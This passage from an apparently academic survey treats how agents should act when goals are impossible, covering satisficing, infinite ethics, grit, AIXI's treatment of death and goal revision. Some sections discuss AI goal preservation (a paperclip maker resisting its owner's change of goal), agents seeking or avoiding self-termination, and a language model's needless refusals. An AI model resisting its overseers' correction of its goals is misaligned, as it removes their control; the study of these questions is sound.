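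This is the procrastination paradox, and the mistake lies in the machine's trust in its later self. Each day's conclusion relies on the next day's reasoning, so the machine never presses the button. It assumes that its own proofs are always reliable, but logicians have shown that no consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic can prove this about itself.

Arntzenius and colleagues describe related cases that involve no faulty proof. A man in Purgatory can earn two days in Heaven by first spending a day in Hell. Each evening he receives the same offer and accepts it, so he spends eternity in Hell. His error is to judge each offer without considering that he will accept the next one too. In another case, Fred must say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions and wins a large prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he never has a reason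 to prefer "1", and he says "0" every time. They think Fred was irrational if he could have formed an intention at the start that made "1" more likely, but did not. If he could not have formed such an intention, he made no irrational decision.

Satisficing doesn't prevent procrastination. For a machine whose only goal is to press the button at some time, pressing it later is good enough, so it can postpone the press every day. A deadline prevents this because the machine can't postpone the press any further on the last permitted day. The immortal with the wine needs something similar, and Schmidtz suggests a self-imposed rule to drink it by the end of the year.

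### Satisficing as a way to save effort

Herbert Simon's satisficers settle for good enough because looking for the best takes time and information. Schmidtz therefore treats satisficing as a rule for when to stop searching. A satisficer in a cafeteria takes the first meal that is tasty and nutritious enough. An optimiser continues to the end of the counter or until time runs out. A more sophisticated optimiser stops once the likely gain from looking further no longer justifies the time and effort. All three might choose the same meal, but the sophisticated optimiser, unlike the satisficer, has to estimate the chance of finding something better.

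Making that estimate may take more effort than it is worth. Someone buying toothpaste could try to work out exactly when to stop comparing brands, but they would need information about the brands they haven't looked at. Schmidtz thinks that in such cases even a person who wants the best life overall should settle for good enough toothpaste. They can then use the saved effort for something more important.

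An essay in *Satisficing and Maximizing* gives an even simpler form of the rule, which is to choose any action that guarantees a satisfactory outcome. At a racetrack, someone satisfied to go home with the money they brought can decline to bet without estimating any horse's chances. The rule protects the agent from the long shots that tempt a maximiser, but only if some option is sure to be satisfactory.

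### Choosing the lesser good

On Simon's account, a firm that knows of several options above its aspiration level takes the best of them. Slote (1985), in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, went further and argued that a rational person may knowingly turn down a better option for one that is good enough. For example, you might turn down a free mid-afternoon snack from the refrigerator beside your desk because you are fine as you are, even though you would enjoy it, you aren't on a diet, and it wouldn't spoil your dinner. Few people would call this irrational.

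One could object that someone who refuses the snack doesn't really regard it as a good. Slote therefore adds a case with higher stakes. The hero of a fairy tale has one wish and asks for enough money to keep his family comfortable for life. He admits that he would be better off with more, but keeps to his request when the wish-giver asks if he is sure. Slote observes that fairy tales are quick to condemn foolish wishes but don't generally condemn this one. The hero isn't an ascetic, because he wants to be satisfied and has no desire for more than that. The Epicureans recommended modest desires as a means to a more pleasant life, but Slote's moderate person isn't moderate for the sake of anything else.

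Schmidtz replies with the example of a house sale. Two buyers make firm offers of $200,000 and $210,000 at the same time, and the seller considers both satisfactory but prefers the larger. The seller can't justify taking $200,000 by saying that it is satisfactory, because $210,000 is too. Whatever makes $210,000 better is a reason to take it, and the seller has no reason to take the smaller offer instead. Schmidtz suspects that we approve of sellers who accept the first good offer because refusing one is risky in real life. Slote asks us to imagine that there is no risk, but our intuitions come from a world where there is.

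Moderation can still be rational on Schmidtz's view if there is a reason for it. A lawyer may have modest ambitions to leave time for her children, or because a realistic target will improve her work more than an impossible one. She may also simply prefer a moderate life. In each case, the modest choice is the best one for her life as a whole.

Tucker distinguishes two kinds of people whom this debate tends to conflate. The first wants as much of some good as possible but accepts less because of something else, such as a duty to her family. The second wants only a certain amount, purely for its own sake. Tucker counts only the second as a satisficer and thinks Slote's examples don't show that such a person is rational, because those examples may equally well describe the first. He also argues that the three best-known objections to satisficing fail, so he finds no good argument on either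 side. Jitendranath, in *Optimization and Beyond*, argues that if "good enough" means reaching some threshold on a scale of better and worse, any choice of threshold is arbitrary.

### Why satisficing is strongest where nothing is best

Schmidtz's objection to Slote is much weaker when there is no best option. The house seller can avoid criticism by taking the larger offer, but in the number game every answer passes up a better one, so doing so can't count against any answer in particular. An agent that refused to settle would never name a number and would get nothing.

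Slote's fairy tale may owe some of its appeal to the fact that, if the hero can ask for any sum of money, there is no largest sum to ask for. Slote himself notes that people who are unsure how much good extra money would do them can't be optimising when they name a specific amount. So the hero's choice may be reasonable, but that doesn't show that anyone may refuse the larger of two firm offers.

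Choices like these don't support satisficing in Tucker's strict sense. A player who names a trillion may want as much utility as possible and stop only because there is no largest amount. So an agent with an unachievable goal can settle for a good enough result without giving up the goal.

Jitendranath's worry about arbitrary thresholds is harder to answer, because the number game provides no reason to set the threshold at a trillion rather than three. In practice, the drawbacks of carrying on often provide such a reason. A longer number takes longer to say, so a player who might die before finishing it has a reason to stop somewhere. Given such drawbacks, there may even be a best option, which the maximiser can choose as usual.

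### When the level is out of reach

If no option reaches a satisficer's aspiration level and it treats that level as an all-or-nothing goal, every option scores zero and it has no basis for choosing, like the paperclip maker under goal (b). *Satisficing and Substantive Values* (2014) distinguishes two versions of the view that do tell the agent what to do. The first sets an absolute level and requires an agent that cannot reach it to do everything it can to improve matters. The second requires the agent to achieve a reasonable percentage of the largest improvement it could make.

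Suppose a machine has no clips and enough matter to make only 1,000. The first version, with an absolute level of 2,000 clips, requires it to make all 1,000. The second, with the percentage set at 75, lets it stop at 750. If the machine already had 2,000 clips, the first version would let it make no more, while the second would still require another 750. So a satisficer behaves exactly like a maximiser when it can't reach its absolute level, and anyone who chose satisficing to restrain a machine would lose that restraint by setting the level too high.

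Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, studied what an unreachable level does to an agent that is still learning about its options. The agent faces a row of slot machines, each of which pays out with its own unknown probability. It values each machine by the formula

value = (share of past plays) × (average payout − S)

where S is its aspiration level, and it always plays the machine with the highest value. If a machine's average is above S, its value is positive and increases with its share of the plays, so the agent tends to stay with it. If every average is below S, every value is negative. A machine that the agent has rarely tried then has the smallest penalty, so the agent keeps going back to the machines it has neglected.

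Suppose one machine pays 1 with probability 0.6 and another pays 1 with probability 0.3. When S is above both, the plays settle into proportions that make share × shortfall equal for the two machines. With S at 0.9, the shortfalls are 0.3 and 0.6, so the better machine gets two thirds of the plays and the worse one still gets a third.

| Aspiration level | Long-run share of plays on the better machine | Average payout per play |
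|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | nearly all | 0.60 |
| 0.65 | 87.5% | 0.56 |
| 0.90 | 66.7% | 0.50 |
| 1.00 | 63.6% | 0.49 |

The higher this agent aims above what is possible, the less it receives. Aiming very low is also risky, because both machines meet a level of 0.2 and the agent may settle on the worse one.

Shinriki and colleagues show that the rule is equivalent to estimating each machine's payout as a mixture of S and the machine's observed average, with more weight on S when the machine has a smaller share of the plays. In one simulation, they set S at 0.6 and, for 100 plays, made the agent alternate between a machine paying 0.2 and one paying 0.8. The agent then abandoned the worse machine, and its estimate for that machine drifted back up to 0.6, although it still had all its data. When no machine's payout reaches S, this drift makes abandoned machines look promising again, and the agent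 keeps exploring.

The researchers also ran 1,000 simulations with eight machines and an aspiration level of 1, which a machine could meet only by paying out every time. With the level fixed, the agent's total loss, compared with always playing the best machine, kept growing at a steady rate. A second version of the agent lost much less. It adjusted its level to just above the best average payout it had found, by a margin that shrank as evidence against the other machines built up. As the margin shrinks, the level approaches that average, so the adjusted satisficer comes to behave much like a maximiser.

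These results come from machines with fixed probabilities and payouts of 0 or 1. Shinriki and colleagues haven't proved that their adjustment is the best one or compared the model with the behaviour of real animals or people. The model does fit a pattern they cite from foraging studies, where animals tend to prefer variable food sources when they expect to find less than they need, and reliable ones when they expect enough. Dubins and Savage's gambler had a similar reason to play boldly when she was far from her target.

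### Lowering several targets in order

The economist Reinhard Selten developed a theory of how an agent with several goals should lower its targets when it can't meet them all. It began in work with Heinz Sauermann in 1962 and is called aspiration adaptation theory. Selten's agent doesn't combine its goals into a single utility function, so it can't calculate how much of one is worth giving up for another. It has a separate aspiration level for each goal and adjusts them one step at a time. Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models*, set out the procedure:

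- If no option meets every level, the agent lowers one of them by a step. Selten calls the goal that gives way the retreat variable. It need not be the least urgent goal, and it can change as the levels change.
- If some option meets every level, the agent tries to raise a level by a step, starting with its most urgent goal.
- When it can't raise any level further, it stops and chooses an option that meets them all.

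Suppose a buyer scores flats from 0 to 4 for size, location and price, where a higher score for price means a cheaper flat. She starts by asking for 3 on each. Three flats are for sale:

| Flat | Size | Location | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 1 |

None of them meets her levels. If she lowers her level first on price and then on size, her levels become 2, 3 and 2, and she buys flat B. If she lowers her level twice on location, they become 3, 1 and 3, and she buys flat A. She can't raise any level in either case. The order in which she lowers her levels therefore decides which flat she buys, and the theory doesn't determine what that order should be. Selten also left open where the initial levels come from.

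Selten avoided optimisation because it leads to an infinite regress when a problem is unfamiliar and time is short. The agent would first have to work out the best way to spend its time on the problem, and before that the best way to spend time working that out, and so on. People seem to use something like Selten's procedure. Hegelich and colleagues describe a study by Avi Rosenfeld and Sarit Kraus in which computer science students wrote 98 programs to solve two optimisation problems. None of the programs used the exact optimal method, and about three quarters followed the pattern of Selten's theory.

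Selten's "cautious optimism" is the part of the theory most relevant to goals that may be impossible. When searching uses up a limited stock of time or money, the agent lowers a level only once it can recognise that the level is out of reach, not just because it hasn't found a suitable option yet.

The original scheme has no lowest level, so if every option is terrible, the agent will keep lowering its levels until it accepts one. Hegelich and colleagues added floors below which the levels can't fall. They built the scheme into a small language model that scores each proposed action on several goals and chooses without writing out any reasoning. If every action falls below at least one floor, the model refuses them all, as it did in all 80 test cases where every option was unacceptable.

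This is weak evidence for Selten's rules, because a plain version of the same model with an added "refuse" option also refused in all 80 cases. The rules made a difference when the researchers changed the priorities or floors, which had no effect on the plain version. But another version, which was just given the priorities in its prompt, scored almost as well as the full system on one of the team's two main test sets (78% against 83%) and better on the other (85.5% against 81.5%). Most of the tests were the team's own, and four of the five authors work for the company behind the system.

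The floors also caused many needless refusals. On easy moral choices, where one option was clearly acceptable, the system chose correctly only 38% of the time, against 94% for a comparison model trained on the same data. The researchers explain that it sometimes scored both options at about 2.7 when the floor was 3. With a hard floor, a small scoring error can cause a refusal, so the floor works only as well as the agent can judge its options.

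### When a lower target becomes a different goal

Selten's small steps could eventually take the buyer from a large flat in the centre to a caravan on the ring road. Whether she still has the same goal depends on what her levels were for. Schmidtz describes someone who sets out to find the best house available within a month, is badly disappointed for two weeks, and then gladly takes one that meets much lower expectations. If the original expectations were a guess about the market, lowering them corrects a mistaken belief. This buyer wanted a home that would help the rest of life go well, and the lesser house may still do that.

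This also suggests where the lowering has to stop. A flat with no room for the buyer's children doesn't house her family. If she accepts it for herself alone, she has a new goal, even if she reached it one step at a time. An all-or-nothing goal can't be lowered at all without becoming a different goal. A mathematician who can't prove a statement because it is false may do well to prove a weaker one, but the weaker theorem isn't a partial proof of the original.

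It also matters what the agent would do if its prospects improved. Selten's agent raises its levels again as soon as some option allows it, and the slot-machine player recalculates its level each time from the one it started with. Both lower their targets only for as long as they have to. An agent that would ignore its original level even if that level came within reach has replaced its goal, which some philosophers consider the right response to impossibility. A satisficer that can rewrite itself might also become a maximiser, since it may judge that option good enough.

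If the original goal really is impossible, its prospects never improve, and an agent that has lowered its target may make the same choices as one that has replaced its goal for as long as they both exist. They differ only if they still think the original goal might be achievable. In that case, only the agent that lowered its target has a reason to put some effort into checking whether it is.

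## The view that the agent should stop trying

Expected utility theory supports the common claim that there is no point in attempting the impossible. It does not support what people usually mean by this, which is that one should stop. If every option has the same expected utility, then every option is a best option, so a maximiser may either stop or carry on.

### Why indifference is not inactivity

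Under goal (b), with matter for only 1,000 clips, the paperclip maker's three plans all score 0. The machine's next action then depends on how it breaks ties, which its designer may never have considered. If it takes the first of the tied plans on its list, its action depends on the order of the list. If it picks at random, it stands idle a third of the time. If it keeps doing what it was already doing unless another plan scores higher, it stays idle if it was idle, and if it was making clips, it goes on making them even though they don't raise its score.

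The tie includes harmful plans, since wrecking the factory also produces fewer than 2,000 clips and so scores the same as switching off. But almost any second consideration breaks the tie. The machine idles if the electricity bill counts even slightly against a plan, and keeps working if its designers give it a small reward for looking busy.

An agent may also be unable to compare its options, which is different from finding them equally good. In *Grit*, Morton and Paul (2019) mention the philosopher John Broome's example of Abraham, who keeps taking Isaac to the mountain and back because he can't decide whether to sacrifice him, and ends up displeasing both God and his son. Switching between exactly equal options does no harm unless the switching itself is harmful, but when options are incomparable, a series of switches that each seem permissible may turn out worse than sticking with either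 option.

### Infinitarian paralysis

The same kind of tie may arise for anyone whose goal is to increase the total value in the universe. The universe may be infinite even if the region we can affect is finite. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, note that an influential theory of the early universe implies infinitely many near-copies of any local event. If the universe already contains infinitely many good lives, saving one more leaves the total at infinity.

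Bostrom named this problem "infinitarian paralysis" and thought that if nobody could solve it, we would have to reject moral theories that judge acts by adding up value. The name is slightly misleading, because doing nothing is only tied with the other options. Someone who cares only about the total may save a life, go on holiday or commit a murder, since all three leave the total unchanged.

Even if an agent gives an infinite universe only a 1% chance, the expected total is infinite whatever the agent does. If the universe contains infinite suffering as well as infinite happiness, the total may be undefined, in which case the options aren't even tied.

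Bounding utility doesn't help here. If the utility of *n* happy lives is n/(n + k), a universe with infinitely many of them is already at the limit, so one more life adds nothing. Comparing averages also fails, because saving one person doesn't change the average over infinitely many. Discounting later benefits can make the value of an endless future finite, but it gives our distant descendants almost no weight, and it doesn't help with infinitely many inhabited planets that exist now.

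### Counting only what an act changes

The most natural reply is to compare two outcomes only by their differences, a principle Tarsney and Wilkinson call Sum of Differences. Suppose that one act would give a good life, worth 1, to each of the second and third people in an endless line, while another act would give a good life only to the first. Everyone after the third person has a good life in either case.

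| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First act | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |
| Second act | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | … |
| Difference | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | … |

Both totals are infinite, but the differences add up to 1, so the first act is better. A similar principle covers gambles by comparing how likely each act is to produce each amount of value for each person. A half chance of saving three people is then better than saving one for certain, as it would be in a finite world. Tarsney and Wilkinson point out that nearly every proposal for extending total value to infinite worlds agrees with these two principles. An agent that can affect only a finite part of the universe can therefore reason as if that part were all there is.

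On this reply, not every pair of outcomes can be ranked. If an act would benefit infinitely many people by 1 and harm infinitely many others by 1, the sum depends on the order in which we add the differences, so the principle doesn't apply. Tarsney and Wilkinson think that acts with infinite predictable effects are improbable but physically possible, and that such acts raise unsolved problems.

The reply also gives up a strong form of impartiality. Imagine two worlds with the same infinite population. In the first, every fourth person has a good life, and in the second, every second person does. Sum of Differences ranks the second world higher because it is better for infinitely many people and worse for nobody. But we could pair the good lives in the two worlds one-to-one, and do the same with the remaining lives. Someone who cared only about how many lives there are of each kind, and not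 about who lives them, would therefore have to call the worlds equally good. *Infinite ethics and the limits of impartiality* (2026) goes further and argues that a rational agent who wants only what is best for each of infinitely many people must care about some of them more than others.

It also matters whether we add up value across people or across times. In an example from the philosopher James Cain, an endless line of immortal people all start out happy, and each day one more of them becomes unhappy forever. On any day, infinitely many people are happy and only finitely many are not. Yet each person has finitely many happy days followed by infinitely many unhappy ones. If the moods are reversed, the world looks worse than the original when compared day by day, although everyone in it would be better off.

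Ord still adds up value, but uses hyperreal numbers to do it. If each person in an endless line has one unit of value, the total is the hyperreal number ω, and removing one person's unit gives ω − 1, which is smaller. Some totals, such as 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …, depend on an arbitrary choice made in constructing the hyperreals and can be either positively or negatively infinite. But adding 7 to any one term raises the total by exactly 7 whichever choice is made, so finite acts still matter.

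A drawback of this method is that the total depends on position. Putting an empty place at the front of the line 1, 2, 3, … turns it into 0, 1, 2, 3, … and lowers the total by ω, although everyone in it is as well off as before. Ord replies that taking one unit from everybody in the original line would give the same result, which must be worse. In space, the method needs a point from which to start adding, and no point is physically privileged.

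On all of these replies, saving a life is better than not saving it, so the choice between them hardly matters for ordinary acts. The tie came from measuring each act's worth by a total that no act could change, which is a good reason to change the measure rather than to stop helping people.

### When ending counts as zero

In some formal models, stopping is strictly better than carrying on. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies AIXI, the theoretical agent that considers all computable environments. At each step, the agent acts and then receives an observation and a reward. Some of the programs it considers run for ever without producing the next observation, so its probabilities for that observation can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, meaning it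 observes nothing more and takes no further action.

They prove that an agent with such a model behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0 at every step. The agent values a plan by adding up its possible future rewards, each weighted by its probability and discounted for delay. Futures in which the agent is dead add nothing to this sum, just as they would if the model included them with rewards of 0, so the agent treats death as worth 0 without being programmed to.

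Suppose each reward counts for 0.9 times as much as it would have one step earlier. A reward of −1 at every step for ever is then worth

−1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − … = −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10

Carrying on brings −1 per step and is worth −10, while ending is worth 0, so the agent prefers to end. If we add 2 to every reward, carrying on brings +1 per step and is worth +10. Ending is still worth 0, so the agent now prefers to carry on.

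In ordinary decision theory, adding the same constant to the utility of every outcome changes no choice. The difference here is that the extra 2 goes only to steps that the agent is alive to experience. One more step brings a bonus of 2, ten steps bring a discounted bonus of about 13, and living for ever brings 20. The designer has in effect paid the agent to survive. If the model instead included death as an explicit state, and its reward also rose from 0 to 2, the order would stay the same:

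| | Carry on for ever | End, as an explicit state | End, as missing probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 added to every reward | +10 | +20 | 0 |

Multiplying the rewards by a positive number makes no difference in either model, because the reward for death stays 0. Martin and colleagues show that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if its rewards can't be negative and it can gain something by living, and seeks it if its rewards are always negative. Death is the worst possible result when rewards are between 0 and 1, and the best when they are between −1 and 0.

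A designer who wants a task finished quickly might give an agent a reward of −1 for every step until it succeeds. If the task is impossible, this agent has a reason to stop. With a reward of 0 per step, it is indifferent between stopping and continuing, and with +1 per step, it will work on the task forever if it has no better source of reward.

The penalty can also make the agent end too soon. Suppose the tenth step brings a prize of 100 and finishes the run if the task is possible. After discounting, the prize is worth about 38.7 at the start, and the penalties for ten steps add up to about 6.5. An agent that can quit after the tenth step if no prize comes should try whenever its chance of success is above about 17%. If it must choose at the start between ending and carrying on until it succeeds, the chance has to be above about 24%. The option of quitting later makes it reasonable to attempt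 less promising tasks, which is also an argument for letting language models report that a task can't be done.

An agent that loses a point at every step, whatever it does, can stop its losses only by ending the process. If it loses a point only when it works, idling is enough. A designer who wants a machine to give up quietly should therefore penalise effort rather than time.

Martin and colleagues suggest that giving an agent negative rewards might serve as a safety measure, because once the agent became capable enough to destroy itself, it would do so instead of making itself more intelligent. They acknowledge that such an agent would itself be dangerous and that it would be hard to give it a safe way to end its own existence.

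Having to learn about the environment also complicates this view, because the agent never observes its own death, so every risk it survives makes the world look safer. Suppose it starts out thinking it equally likely that its actions are safe and that each carries a 10% chance of death. After surviving 20 steps, it gives the dangerous hypothesis a probability of only about 11%, even if that hypothesis is true. An agent that hoped to die by taking such actions would become less and less confident that it could.

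These theorems concern agents that no computer could run, and Martin and colleagues warn against assuming that real systems will behave the same way. But the same arithmetic applies whenever rewards stop at the end of a run. Where zero falls on the reward scale partly determines whether continuing the run would raise or lower the agent's total reward.

### Intending the impossible

People usually abandon a project because they have lost confidence in it, and philosophers disagree about how far that confidence may exceed what the evidence supports. Morton and Paul hold that a student can sincerely commit to getting a PhD while thinking she will probably fail, but she must at least believe that success is possible.

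The philosopher Berislav Marušić defends the more demanding view that someone who resolves to do something that is up to them, such as quitting smoking, should believe they will do it, even if most people who make the same resolution fail. But an action is up to us only if we won't fail as long as we keep trying. Trying can't achieve the impossible, so even this view doesn't support resolving to do what we know can't be done.

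People can work hard at something they believe is impossible. A student might know that mathematicians have proved that an arbitrary angle can't be divided into three equal parts with a compass and an unmarked straightedge, but still try it to see where her attempts go wrong. Her aim is then to understand the proof, which she can achieve. But she can't sensibly make plans that depend on succeeding in dividing the angle.

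### Grit and the case for quitting

When success is unlikely but not impossible, expected utility gives a simple case for quitting. Suppose the student values a PhD at 100 and a law career at 60, assigns 0 to failing at either, and thinks she has a 90% chance of succeeding in law. Pursuing law therefore has an expected utility of 54, so she should leave the PhD as soon as her chance of getting it falls below 54%, which might happen after one bad term.

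Morton and Paul object that someone who always followed this advice would rarely finish anything difficult. Long projects and relationships nearly always go through periods when the prospects look poor, and a person who quits whenever this happens will need a lot of luck to complete one. They propose that committing to a goal can raise the amount of evidence a person needs before changing their estimate of success. The student gets a poor grade, misses deadlines and waits a long time for feedback from her advisers. She keeps track of all this and considers it when deciding how to work, but she doesn't yet conclude that she will fail.

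Morton and Paul answer the charge of wishful thinking by arguing that inconclusive evidence often allows more than one reasonable estimate, and that equally rational people can differ in how much evidence they require before changing their minds. A person may use a standard that protects against premature despair, provided it is also acceptable on grounds of accuracy alone. The usefulness of confidence then helps determine the standard, but it is never evidence that the student will succeed.

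Morton and Paul prefer this defence of persistence to several others. People who refused to reconsider their plans, as one simple account of commitment suggests, would miss good reasons to quit. Another defence is that people can act on hope while privately believing that success is very unlikely. Morton and Paul think hope makes most sense for people with no good alternative, such as someone who is seriously ill or unjustly imprisoned, but the student could go to law school.

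The account doesn't permit anyone to persist in the face of compelling evidence that success is impossible or highly unlikely. Nor can a person set aside old evidence by making a new commitment, because the commitment raises the standard only for new evidence. Morton and Paul imagine an adult who has often tried to run a mile in under ten minutes, has never managed it, and now resolves to become a world-class middle-distance runner. Her failed attempts are already decisive evidence against her succeeding.

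Whether grit is worth having also depends on circumstances. Morton and Paul cite research in which people who scored high on perseverance were more likely to complete initial training at West Point, the US military academy, though they note that a review of many such studies gave reasons for scepticism. A student with little money who stays in a difficult class and fails it could lose a scholarship and have to leave college, so that student may do better to react quickly to signs of failure.

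The argument therefore supports persistence mainly when a goal looks impossible because of repeated setbacks. People can reasonably disagree about what will happen after rejections or bad grades. A correct proof that the goal is impossible leaves much less room for disagreement, and a person who has checked it carefully can't justify continuing by appealing to grit.

### Where the reason to stop comes from

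The student has a reason to leave her PhD because she values something else that she could do with the time. An agent with only an all-or-nothing goal has no such alternative, so someone who wants it to stop must add a cost. Let success be worth V, let p be the increase in its probability from trying, and let c be the cost of the effort. Trying is worthwhile only if

p × V > c

If p is exactly zero, stopping is better as long as trying has any downside. If p is above zero, stopping is better only when the downside outweighs the expected benefit of trying. For example, if the downside of running the paperclip maker is a millionth as large as the value of success, it will stand idle rather than take its one-in-two-million chance of making 2,000 clips. The same downside would hardly affect its choice in the larger world, where the fast run has an even chance of success.

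This works because V is fixed. If utility were unbounded, a large enough payoff would outweigh any fixed cost. The agent's own utility function must also include the cost. A machine whose utility depends only on reaching 2,000 clips has no reason to save its owner money on electricity.

With a graded goal, the agent should stop early only if the next step would take more effort than it is worth. If each clip is worth 1 and the effort of making it subtracts 0.2, the machine should use all the matter it has, whether or not there is enough for 2,000 clips. A penalty for every step builds a reason to stop into the goal, but the agent then aims to end the run and may do so even when it could have done the task.

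## The view that the agent should revise the goal

An agent that replaces an impossible goal, rather than only giving it up, may still do some good. People often replace goals. A runner whose knee will never recover takes up swimming, and a traveller who finds no direct flight books one with a stop. The traveller has changed only a means, because the aim was always to reach the other city. Changing a final goal, one that an agent pursues for its own sake, is more controversial. A standard argument implies that a rational agent will normally refuse to do it.

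### The case for keeping the goal

Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that intelligent systems will try to preserve their goals, and Bostrom later made a similar argument. An agent must judge any proposed change by its current goal, and it is more likely to achieve that goal if it keeps pursuing it. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that resists being made to value checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

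If a goal is graded, learning that full success is impossible doesn't weaken this argument. Suppose the paperclip maker has matter for only 1,000 clips. If it keeps goal (c), which measures how close it gets to 2,000 clips, it scores −1,200. If it adopts a goal of making thumbtacks, it will make no clips and score −2,000 on goal (c).

The philosopher Gallow asks in *Instrumental Divergence* whether the argument holds for an agent whose desires we know nothing about. The agent can keep or change its desires before choosing between *a* and *b*. The new desires would make it choose *a*, so the change makes no difference if it already prefers *a* and makes it worse off if it prefers *b*. If the agent also cares about what its desires are, the change can be an improvement. It then compares three outcomes: *a* with its current desires, *b* with its current desires, and *a* with the new ones. If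 their values are independent random draws from the same distribution, the outcome with the new desires is best only a third of the time.

Gallow also describes a case where an agent should change its goal. The agent wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing the left button makes the agent want only to press the right one, and pressing the right one makes it want only to press the left. If the agent refused to change its goal, it could never press the left button.

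Most agents have more than one goal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that what helps an agent achieve one goal may not serve its goals as a whole. An agent might therefore do well to drop an impossible goal that takes up memory or attention its other goals could use.

### When there is nothing to lose

The argument for keeping a goal doesn't apply when the goal is all-or-nothing and certain to fail. If only reaching 2,000 clips counts and there is only enough matter for 1,000, the paperclip maker scores 0 whether it keeps its goal or adopts another. Its owner would prefer it to value every clip equally, because it would then make some. But those clips are worth nothing under its current goal, so it has no reason to switch either.

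The outcome again depends on how the agent breaks ties. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes an agent that modifies itself only for a strict gain, because any other change would take effort without bringing improvement. Such an agent would keep an unachievable goal forever. An agent that accepted any change that left it no worse off could end up with any goal, including a dangerous one.

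The machine's one-in-a-million doubt about the shortage of matter can break the tie, depending on the new goal. If the new goal is to make as many clips as possible, the machine will choose the fast run, as it would have done anyway, so it loses nothing. If the new goal is to minimise the squared difference between the number of clips and 2,000, it will choose the slow run and lose its one-in-two-million chance of success. It would therefore let its owner make the first change but resist the second.

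Some philosophers hold that abandoning a goal is never a failure of instrumental rationality, which concerns choosing means to one's goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* discusses the view that someone who has a goal but doesn't intend the necessary means can become coherent by intending the means, dropping the goal, or ceasing to believe that the means is necessary. Critics object that these options are not equally rational.

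Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent that abandons its goal never fails to take a required means to a goal it has, because by the time it fails to take the means, it no longer has the goal. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic gave the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue and needs two days to do it. She will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. The critic argues that she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and keeping her goal is a necessary means to getting one.

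The critic seems right about Marian, but this reply works only because she can still paint the wall. If someone has already knocked it down, keeping the goal doesn't help her achieve anything. Another commenter noted that a short-sighted paperclip maker with no materials could change its goal while idle, since none of its actions would make any clips. A machine that looked further ahead would keep its goal in case materials arrived later. So both sides can agree that an agent may abandon a goal it knows it can never achieve, although this doesn't show that it should.

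### Ontological crises

An agent may have to revise its goal if it learns that the things the goal refers to don't exist. An agent's ontology is the set of things and states in its model of the world. De Blanc uses the term "ontological crisis" for what happens when an agent adopts a new ontology in which its old goal is no longer well defined. For example, a machine whose goal concerns atoms has to translate that goal before it can use a model without atoms.

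de Blanc's method uses a map, φ, from states of the new model to states of the old one. A new state may correspond to several old states with different probabilities, and its utility is the average of their utilities:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(old state, given s) × U_old(old state)

The method also uses a second map, from the old model to the new one, and chooses the two maps so that each model can simulate the other as closely as possible. For example, an agent can predict what will happen if it moves left by using the new model directly, or by translating its position into the old model, making the prediction there and translating the answer back. With good maps, the two predictions nearly agree for every action, and the two models also predict nearly the same observations. De Blanc measures disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical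 and grows as one becomes a worse approximation to the other. The best maps have the smallest total disagreement.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc ran a program ten times, each time starting with random maps and gradually improving them. The best run gave the translation below. The last column applies the same map to a graded goal, in which each step to the right in the old corridor adds 1.

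| New cell | Matching old cell | Utility if only the right end counts | Utility if each step adds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The agent should still go to the right end, as most people would expect. De Blanc offered the method only as a starting point. It applies to models with finitely many states, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent's sensors and movements stay the same.

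A more basic problem is that the method gives every new state a utility, however badly the two models match, so it never shows that a goal has no counterpart. It also matches cells by how they behave, regardless of why the designer wanted the agent to stand in a particular one. If the designer wanted the agent three steps from the left wall, next to a power socket, the agent should now stop in the fourth cell.

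### Rescuing a goal

Sometimes the new theory shows how to translate the goal. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. The article recommends "rescuing" the value by recognizing that warmth was this motion all along, rather than concluding that warmth doesn't really exist and that the world contains nothing they value. On this view, these people should go on preferring a warm summer to a cold winter.

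Suppose someone believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, which doesn't exist, and decided that caloric was what they valued. The article suggests that they go back to their original feelings about warmth and start again from there, rather than look for the most similar thing, perhaps electricity. In the same way, a person searching for a fountain of eternal youth shouldn't settle for an ordinary fountain, because research on ageing has much more to do with why they wanted it.

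How far back to go is less clear when a goal doesn't depend on a factual mistake. In another of Arbital's examples, Alice believes in private property but begins to wonder how anyone can own atoms, since her body constantly exchanges them with the air. She could extend her theory to cover atoms, or return to her feelings about ownership and deserved reward and build a new theory from those. The article leaves open which she should do.

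Consistency can't settle the question, because a person who no longer values warmth at all is as consistent as one who values moving particles. The argument for rescue is meant for people who are still undecided, and it relies on their sense that it would be odd to end up valuing nothing. It has much less force for a machine with an explicit utility function. Every option open to the paperclip maker may have utility 0, but its utility function assigns no penalty for that.

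### The theory of the second best

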